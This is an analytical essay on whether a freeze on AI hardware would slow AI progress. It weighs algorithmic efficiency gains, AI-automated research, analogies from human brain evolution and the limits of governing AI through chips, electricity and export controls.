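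Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains in a controlled experiment rather than guessing at them. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

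There are good reasons why this is so much lower than sixfold. The experiment used only public methods and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it left out reinforcement learning. Its largest runs were ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han think that better designs mattered mostly because they made huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. That benefit wouldn't show up in an experiment with small models. The gain from data, however, may be smaller at the frontier, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

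### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In a rare disclosure for a leading company, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the leading models of 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute.

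Kaplan thinks algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He also expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026).

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more, with perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5. He thinks the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so a company could now reach the same level with 10²⁶ FLOP. He infers these figures from prices and hardware, and he had to lower his earlier estimates for other Claude models after the disclosure.

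Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which also matters for the sixfold estimate. If they overestimated compute by more for recent models than for earlier ones, the compute needed for a given ability has fallen faster than they thought.

The disclosure also implies that a single run uses a small part of the available hardware. Colossus 2 had the capacity of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. If each H100-equivalent sustains 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.6 days and 38 times as much in 100 days. Companies use the rest of their chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers.

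### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated the sevenfold acceleration in the fall of OpenAI's loss by fitting two straight lines to the company's figures, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times.

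The decline in Anthropic's loss has also sped up, though by less. The loss fell about 0.018 a year between the first Claude in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279), and about 0.043 a year between April (0.250) and November 2026 (0.225). The true speedup is probably smaller than the factor of 2.4 between these rates, because the November model was internal and the April model was probably finished some time before its release. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

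Loss misses much of what makes models useful, as 机器之心's figures for OpenAI's models show. If it tracked capability closely, a sevenfold acceleration would make any delay from a hardware shortage very short. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
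| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the best open models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year. So roughly half of their progress came from something other than pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

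In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining a more central role, arguing that other methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text. However, the capability indices have not sped up to match the improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use a long output, which could explain the gap. This is still only a hypothesis.

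### Delayed research and unused compute

The fall in OpenAI's loss may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. By then OpenAI also had far more hardware than its earlier pretraining runs had used. The company may therefore have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then quickly scaled up using the spare compute. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone shows that another is better.

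The earlier figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If research continued during those years but its results did not reach a finished model, loss would stay flat and then drop suddenly.

Averaging the gains over the whole period gives a rough estimate of the underlying rate. METR's two slopes imply that loss fell by about 0.07 between November 2022 and February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. The average over those four years is 0.047 a year, about twice the earlier slope and less than a third of the later one.

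gw's account is specific to OpenAI, though, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Nor does it show that the pace will drop back soon, since it is hard to know how much unused compute and delayed research remain.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Recent models may also train more on code, which would exaggerate their progress on a sample of code. That is less of a concern because Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code.

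The loss figures also can't be used to work out how much of the fall a hardware freeze would have prevented, because they combine the effects of hardware and methods. Using Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling exponent, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in compute. But that exponent was measured on much smaller models and different text, and an unknown part of the 30-fold increase came from using more chips.

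### The delay formula

Suppose that physical compute grows c-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so the time needed for it to grow by a factor of E follows in three steps:

1. With both growing, effective compute rises by a factor of (c × g)^t in t years. Setting this equal to E gives t = ln E / (ln g + ln c).
2. With compute frozen, only efficiency grows, so t = ln E / ln g.
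3. The delay is the difference: ln E / ln g − ln E / (ln g + ln c).

The table uses a hundredfold gain in effective compute, which would lower loss by about 21% with the 2020 exponent. The table also assumes that training compute would otherwise grow four times a year, close to the historical rate of 4.2 times a year.

| Efficiency growth per year (g) | Years needed if compute grows fourfold a year | Years needed if compute is frozen | Delay in years |
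|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Doubling g from 3 to 6 halves the delay, so disagreements about algorithmic progress lead to different estimates of what a hardware freeze can achieve.

The delay also depends on the size of the gain. A tenfold gain is delayed half as long as a hundredfold gain, and a ten-thousandfold gain twice as long. A freeze slows progress to a constant fraction of its usual speed, equal to ln g / (ln g + ln c). That fraction is 44% when g is 3 and 56% when g is 6. After a five-year freeze, AI would be 2.8 years behind its usual course if g is 3, and 2.2 years behind if g is 6.

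A freeze causes a shorter delay if compute was going to grow more slowly anyway. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If c is 2.5 instead of 4, the delay falls to 1.9 years when g is 3 and 0.9 years when g is 6.

The formula assumes that the compute in a training run stops growing as soon as the hardware does. A company whose largest run uses a small part of its chips can keep enlarging its runs for a while by moving chips from other work. If it can quadruple the largest run this way, algorithms have to supply only a 25-fold gain instead of a 100-fold one. The delay then drops from 1.1 years to about four months when g is 6, and from 2.3 years to 1.1 when g is 3. But the company would have fewer chips for experiments and customers, and running fewer experiments could slow the growth of efficiency.

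### Experiments need compute

Researchers measured g in years when companies were buying more chips and hiring more people. The formula assumes that g would stay the same without the additional chips, which is doubtful because AI research uses a lot of compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though he plays down the size of individual training runs.

To find out whether a new method works, researchers usually train one model with it and one without. They may also have to repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. If each test uses 1% of the compute of a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred tests use as much as the run itself, and most of the ideas will probably fail.

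If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more experiments to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Under a freeze, it couldn't run more experiments of the same size. It might get more out of smaller ones, since better methods let a small model do what used to require a large one, but this helps only with ideas whose benefits show up in small models.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to use this dependence to slow AI down. They propose restricting the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, including compute for research, and treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Their plan would work only if researchers can't replace most of the experiments they could no longer run with more careful thought.

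### Gains that appear only at large scale

The transformer brings larger gains at larger scales. If most new methods do too, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from hardware, because companies kept increasing their training compute after they discovered each method.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an example with invented numbers to show how this could distort a company's measurements. Tom Davidson studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought.

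A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency has risen 3.3-fold. To measure the gain under a compute freeze, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

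Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would leave compute little time to grow between measurements and keep the distortion small. Even a small correction to g can still change the length of a delay. A hundredfold gain on frozen hardware takes 3.8 years if algorithms improve 3.3-fold a year, and 5.0 years if they improve 2.5-fold.

Some kinds of improvement probably depend on scale more than others. If better model designs mostly make larger runs possible, as Patel and Han argue, a company that can't enlarge its runs gets much less from those designs. Better data helped even in Patel and Han's small models, so a freeze should do less to slow progress from better data.

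But better data might run out, because companies can only filter the existing internet so many times. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data (text written by AI models) can replace internet data. They call this a crucial question, though they have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail.

### Can AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

AI now does part of the research, which could push g up even during a freeze. Better models can find better algorithms, which produce still better models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

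Whether such a loop would accelerate or fade depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. When total research input doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

In the extreme case, AI does all the research and needs nothing else. Doubling efficiency on fixed chips then roughly doubles the amount of research done each day. Each doubling of the total research done so far takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is 1.2, with each doubling taking 13% less time than the last, and slows down if r is 0.8, with each taking 15% longer. The acceleration when r is above 1 can't continue forever, since efficiency would become infinite in a finite time, but it could go a long way before other limits stopped it.

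Research also needs experiments, which could limit the loop. If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did all the other work instantly would make the project only five times as fast.

The best evidence on how this works in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The main finding, as summarised in Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), was that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up.

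Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the finding implies for each:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. Capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, while the amount of useful research labour grew very quickly.
- **More labour produces more research.** The evidence here is weak. It counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute caps the pace at several times today's.
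- **More research produces better models.** This link looks somewhat stronger than before, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier rather than from more effort.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress on fixed compute has become more likely but is far from certain. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not very confident. The finding also comes from a company whose compute was still growing, and nobody has observed a leading AI company do research for years with no new chips.

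It's also possible that AI researchers had little to do with the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares when progress accelerated at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speed-up, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again too, but each company's rate of progress doubled only once. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

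Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. However, nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't rule out a contribution from AI researchers, and the public data for Anthropic are sparse.

Davidson's framework partly answers this objection. If AI labour did not cause the speed-up, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, unless Anthropic also expanded its staff or its experiments much faster. A higher return to effort would also make the loop stronger. But if the gain came from adopting reasoning training, Anthropic may not be able to repeat it.

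### How much the delay could change

A change in g during a freeze can matter more than the freeze itself. The table again uses a hundredfold gain and compute that would grow fourfold a year without the freeze.

| What happens to efficiency growth | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| It stays at sixfold a year | 1.1 |
| The freeze cuts it from sixfold to threefold a year | 2.7 |
| The freeze cuts it from threefold to 1.9-fold a year | 5.3 |
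| AI doubles its pace from sixfold to 36-fold a year, with or without a freeze | 0.4 |

The estimate of a 5.3-year delay uses the rate that Patel and Han measured with small models and public methods, so it is probably too high for a leading company. The 0.4-year estimate assumes that AI researchers would be just as productive without new chips, which probably overstates their productivity. An estimate of one to three years is easier to defend, but it depends on growth rates that nobody has measured under a freeze.

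AI companies could narrow the range by running the comparison in Davidson's example, in which they train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. Davidson has asked them to publish the results.

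## How far the comparison between brains and AI holds

A human body and an AI company both divide a limited budget between thinking and other needs. The table compares the limits they face.

| | Human brain | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the budget | Food that a person, their parents and their group can gather | Revenue, profits from other businesses and investors' money |
| Cost of building | Many years of growth and learning, repeated for every person | Chips, research and a training run, after which copying is cheap |
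| Cost of running | 17 to 25 watts, nearly constant | Computation for every token, so it rises with use |
| Competing uses | Muscle, gut, fat, immune system and offspring | Research, training and serving customers |
| Transport limits | Slow signals in long axons | Moving data between chips and electricity to the site |
| How the limit eased | Richer food, efficient walking, shared childcare, brain growth after birth | On-site power, new factories, smaller models, better algorithms |

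### Budgets, borrowing and copying

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that species that use more energy than they take in eventually die out. A smarter ape may find more food per hour, which can supply some of the energy its brain uses, but it can still eat only food that grows nearby and that its gut can digest. An AI company can sell to more customers and spend the revenue on more computing. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the four months to April 2026. The company's budget is also limited, since customers will pay only so much, but that limit can rise within months.

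Investors can also pay for something long before it is useful, such as a data centre that will open in 2028 for models nobody has trained yet. Natural selection favours a mutation only for its effects on the animals that carry it now, not for what it might allow their descendants to do a thousand generations later.

Each genetic step therefore has to bring some benefit of its own, and small benefits are easily lost. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) says that a mutation with half the advantage is half as likely to spread through a population and takes twice as long to do so. By that rule, if each step brings a thousandth of the benefit, two steps in a row are a million times less likely to spread. A company, by contrast, can keep working on a method that doesn't help yet, or combine several that are useful only together.

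Biology does allow some borrowing within a family. Econlib (2005) describes an argument by the economist Arthur Robson about hunter-gatherer parents, who feed their children for years before the children can feed themselves. If humans died as young as chimpanzees do, too few children would live long enough to make up for the food they received. Long lives and large brains may therefore have evolved together. But the benefits have to come within a few generations, so this kind of borrowing can't support a brain that would be useful only to distant descendants.

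The biggest difference is probably that a trained model can be copied. If a company spends $1 billion on training and runs a million copies, training costs $1,000 per copy. Children can't inherit what their parents have learned, so each child has to learn it again.

### What carries over from brains to AI

Upkeep can stop the growth of both brains and AI before construction does. An ape that could grow a larger brain might be unable to feed it every day, and a company can train a model that is too expensive to offer to most of its customers. The company has more flexibility than the ape, because it can switch the model off and use the chips for something else.

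Easing one limit also tends to expose another. Once hominins had more food, the size of the birth canal and the slow pace of reproduction mattered more. In AI, chips have recently become a tighter limit than electricity.

A limit on growth can last a very long time without being permanent. Hominins walked upright for more than a million years with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Their brains grew after they found richer food, better uses for a large brain, or both. Limits on AI are unlikely to last nearly as long, because engineers look for ways around a shortage, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help.

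### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

It matters for AI whether brains grew because energy became easier to obtain or because thinking became more valuable. If larger brains kept bringing large benefits, more computing might too.

Yudkowsky argues that they did bring large benefits. He starts from the idea that evolution balances how an animal uses its resources. If a little extra energy helped an animal reproduce more when spent on the immune system than when spent on the brain, selection would shift energy to the immune system until the two benefits were about equal.

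Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it does the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure, and used more energy. He concludes that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

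Yudkowsky also points out that hominin brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, while hominin abilities grew enormously. This counts against the view that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. He thinks an AI might likewise make large gains on existing computers.

Better hardware and better algorithms may also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%. It would be a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company.

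He doesn't claim that we can tell from the fossil record how much intelligence a given amount of brain tissue adds. He thinks most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms. He also accepts that the birth canal could have stopped brains from growing even if much larger ones would have been far more intelligent. But he doubts that humans are right at that limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers didn't die in childbirth.

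A simple formula shows what the argument has to assume. Suppose a brain of size B brings a benefit of b × ln(eB), where b is the value of thinking and e is the efficiency of the brain's wiring. Suppose also that supplying the brain with energy reduces reproduction by p × B, where p is the reduction per unit of brain. Doubling the brain's size always adds the same benefit, so returns diminish quickly.

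1. Making the brain slightly larger adds b / B to the benefit for each unit of size, and p to the cost.
2. The best size is where these are equal, so B = b / p.
3. The efficiency e has dropped out, so better wiring alone leaves brain size unchanged.
4. If p falls to a quarter of its old value, or b rises fourfold, the best size quadruples.

If only the brain's wiring improved, its growth means that returns diminished more slowly than in this formula, as Yudkowsky argues. But if energy also became easier to obtain or thinking became more valuable, brains could have grown fourfold even though returns diminished quickly.

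### Cheaper energy, social rivals and culture

Energy probably became easier to get as hominins found richer food. This can't fully explain why their brains grew, though, because they could have used the extra energy for bigger muscles or more children.

Alternatively, hominins may have needed larger brains to deal with each other. Stout (2018), in *History or Science*, describes how the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar found no such correlation between neocortex size and the amount of fruit in their diet or the size of their range. These results persuaded many researchers that social life was the main cause of brain growth.

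Later evidence is less favourable to this idea. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet and other ecological factors were consistently associated with brain size in primates, though it also found some support for the role of social life. In carnivores, home range size mattered most.

If social competition did drive brain growth, that growth would be a poor guide to the returns on intelligence in general. A slightly cleverer ape can gain a lot by outwitting its rivals, even if it is hardly any better at finding food or making tools. Once the rivals catch up, every ape needs a larger brain just to keep its social rank.

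Culture may have made large brains more useful by giving them more to learn. A child with a large brain gains more from it when other people already know how to make tools, prepare food and find water. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses mathematical models to explore how culture could have driven the evolution of larger brains.

Yudkowsky discusses one objection at length. Humans reached the Moon partly because there are billions of them and they share knowledge through speech and writing. If most human success comes from the one-time step of becoming able to share knowledge this way, larger brains or better algorithms might not bring another gain of the same size.

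Yudkowsky replies that humans may have gone only a small part of the way past the threshold. People can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, whereas AI systems might do both. He concedes that a little knowledge sharing may bring most of the benefit, and that perfect sharing might add much less. Past growth can't settle the matter, but he finds it very unlikely that humans have already crossed every important threshold.

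AI systems benefit from human culture because they train on what people have written. Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, acquires a compressed model of the world from language. If so, AI has already gained some of what language gave humans, and those gains are weak evidence of what additional computing will bring.

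### A simulation of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to separate these explanations with a mathematical model. Each simulated female's genes control how she divides her energy at every age between her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember the skills she needs to obtain food. She may face a challenge alone, with a partner, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

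González-Forero and Gardner took the energy costs of brain and body tissue from measurements and kept them fixed. They varied the mix of challenges and how quickly the returns to learning diminished to find the combination that produced human-sized brains and bodies. In the best match, females faced 60% of challenges alone, 30% with a partner and 10% as a pair against another pair, with no competition between individuals. Their adult brains weighed 1.28 kg, close to the average of 1.31 kg for real women.

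Cooperation made brains smaller because females could rely on a partner's skills. Something similar may have happened in naked mole rats, which cooperate more than other mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size. Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but with bodies that were too small. Some arms races between groups collapsed because large-brained rivals made food so hard to obtain that females no longer benefited from growing a brain and reproduced early instead.

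Human-sized brains evolved only when the returns to learning diminished slowly, so young individuals kept getting better at finding food as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could explain why the returns diminished slowly. By their account, the brain grew mainly because hominins had better uses for it, and the skills hominins learned brought in much of the extra energy it needed.

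The energy figures also suggest why upkeep matters so much. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, about ten times as much as ordinary body tissue. The paper's model measures skill in terabytes. Learning one terabyte takes 250 megajoules, and remembering it takes another 50 every year, so after five years remembering has used as much energy as learning.

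A 1.3 kg brain that spends half its energy on skills can therefore maintain about 4 terabytes (1.3 × 313 × 0.5 / 50). Learning more would be pointless, because the brain couldn't supply the energy to remember it. The figures for learning and memory are less certain than those for tissue.

For each species, González-Forero and Gardner could adjust three of the model's four proportions and choose between two learning curves to match only two numbers, brain mass and body mass, so a close fit is not very surprising. The model also gave roughly the right ages for human childhood and adolescence, which is better evidence because they had not fitted it to those ages.

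McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, praises the method but notes that the model left out culture, so culture's role remains speculative. Some results also depend on details such as how skill affects reproduction. The model's match with fossils is uneven. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles converted its steps to years with a rough assumption about the speed of evolution, the modelled *Homo heidelbergensis* reached its full brain size about a million years too early.

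In the 2024 version of the model, large brains are only a by-product of selection for fertility. If that is right, Yudkowsky can't infer the value of a larger brain from brain growth alone. But the result depends partly on the assumption that an individual's chance of survival is constant. The model therefore leaves out the direct benefit of a brain that helped its owner avoid predators or survive a drought.

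### Brain size and test scores

Comparisons between living people give only a rough measure of the returns to brain size. The largest analysis so far, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. It found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective publication had probably inflated the results somewhat.

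A single large study avoids some of the problems of combining small ones. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a health research project.

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points higher on average. The link may be partly causal. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* used genetic variants associated with brain volume as a kind of natural experiment and found evidence that larger brains contribute to more education and higher income. Factors other than total volume also matter. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, found that intelligence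 was most strongly linked to the surface area of one region near the front of the brain. Men also have larger brains than women on average, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all.

The weak correlation between brain size and intelligence rules out some extreme claims. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superhuman intelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

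Comparisons among healthy adults don't show that a much larger brain would bring little benefit. Their brain volumes vary less than twofold, so other differences can easily hide the effect of size. AI scaling laws also predict small effects over such a narrow range. With the 2020 scaling exponent for compute, 10% more training compute lowers a model's loss by only about 0.5%.

The LessWrong post *scaling laws vs individual differences* asks why some people are so much better than others at difficult work when their brains are nearly the same size. One reply is that human brains also differ in many other ways, such as how well their cells function, whereas researchers can change the size of an AI model and keep everything else the same. Averaging across a whole species cancels out much of this variation, which may be why brain size seems to matter more between species than between people.

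The gap may also look wider than it is because IQ ranks people against each other. A score of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more ability than someone who scores 100. IQ therefore can't measure how much absolute ability a larger brain adds, which a scaling law for brains would have to describe.

### Brain growth and neural-network scaling

Recent papers have directly compared brain growth with AI scaling. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles liken the increase in hominins' neurons to the increase in AI models' parameters, and see the success of larger models as one reason to think that larger brains made hominins more intelligent. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, similarly argue that human thinking is distinguished by a general increase in the capacity to process information, rather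 than by special new abilities. Yudkowsky puts more weight on better algorithms.

*From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) uses scaling laws to suggest a limit on brain size that comes from training time rather than energy. In AI, the compute needed to fully train a model grows with the square of its size. If a human brain takes 15 years to train, Gros reasons, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. AI models also tend to improve most in the later part of training, so a person with the larger brain might lag behind others for the first 40 or 50 years. Even if that person eventually became much more capable, evolution would be unlikely to favour such a long childhood.

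This estimate treats compute as if it were time. A model twice as large needs four times the compute because it has twice the parameters and trains on twice the data. But a brain twice as large also does about twice as much computation each second. If experience arrives at the same rate, the larger brain needs only twice as long to take in twice the data, or 30 years, which would still be a very long childhood.

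Neither version of the rule fits apes well. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so it should take less than two years to train by Gros's rule and five years by the corrected one. Chimpanzees take more than a decade to mature. The time needed for learning may still limit brain size, but it isn't the only thing that determines the length of childhood.

Chiel and colleagues report that energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons in a brain, but with the square of the number of artificial neurons on typical AI chips. In a dense artificial network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so doubling the width of every layer quadruples the connections. A neuron in the brain's thinking areas receives signals from only about 10,000 others. Comparing parameters with synapses mostly removes the difference, because the arithmetic for each token is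 proportional to the number of parameters in use.

*Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) argues that sheer size contributed to human intelligence much as it did to the success of transformers. One possible reason is that, before any learning, a larger network is more likely to contain a small part that happens to suit the task. Training can then strengthen that part, and the brain prunes weak synapses as it learns. This is an analogy, since nobody has shown that larger brains became more capable for this reason.

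Ohmae and Ohmae also cite an estimate that people learn language from about one ten-thousandth as many words as AI systems need. At that ratio, a person would need about a billion words where a model needs 10 trillion. They suggest that the brain's varied cell types and specialised circuits help it learn from so few words. If so, AI developers could make large gains by changing how their models learn, even without making them bigger.

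## Whether supply limits give governments lasting control

Governments can try to ration the supplies that AI needs, which nobody could do with the food that limited brain growth. Rationing gives a government control only if it can decide who gets the scarce resource and keep that power while developers look for ways around it. A shortage alone isn't enough, because when chip factories are full, careful and careless developers both have to wait.

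### Four tests of a controllable resource

The founding statement of this approach is Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can regulate AI through compute because it has four useful properties:

- Governments can detect it, since large-scale AI often takes thousands of chips in one data centre that draws a lot of power.
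- Suppliers can withhold it. A chip is a physical object, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
- Inspectors can count it and check what a developer reports.
- Few firms make it. Chip production has several chokepoints, stages with so few providers that whoever controls them controls access.

Electricity and serving capacity also limit AI, but they meet these tests less well. How well serving capacity meets them depends largely on whether a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters.

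| Test | Electricity | Chips | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, at large sites | Yes, in large clusters | Mainly by the company running the model |
| Suppliers can withhold it | Partly, since developers can generate their own | Yes before a sale, much less afterwards | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones |
| Countable | Yes, but computing per megawatt varies | Yes, in H100-equivalents | Yes, but the work per token varies |
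| Few suppliers | No | Yes | Few for the strongest models, many for open-weight ones |

Electricity use is most helpful for finding large sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the type, size and number of cooling units, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other buildings looked nearly identical but had few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In one image, coloured ghost images around some of the fans suggested that the fans were turning.

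The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's sales. Their estimate for the three buildings already running ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Counting is even harder for a whole country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

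Control over electricity gives governments little power to keep others from developing AI. A town can refuse a data centre, as many Ohio voters did, but the developer can build elsewhere. Foreign governments have no comparable power over China's grid. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese power buildout that could help narrow the AI gap with the US.

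Chips come closest to passing all four tests, but mainly when they are sold. After that, the owner can rent them to customers anywhere in the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, both to enforce its existing controls and to learn how people get around them.

### Export controls on China

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the best test of what a government can achieve by restricting chip sales. The controls have changed several times. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the first rules blocked chips such as Nvidia's A100 and that the government broadened them a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. In April 2025 the government stopped H20 sales too,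 then allowed them again three months later and announced a 15% fee.

Nvidia can now sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China with U.S. government approval. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said the official overseeing the controls had pressed staff to approve these sales faster.

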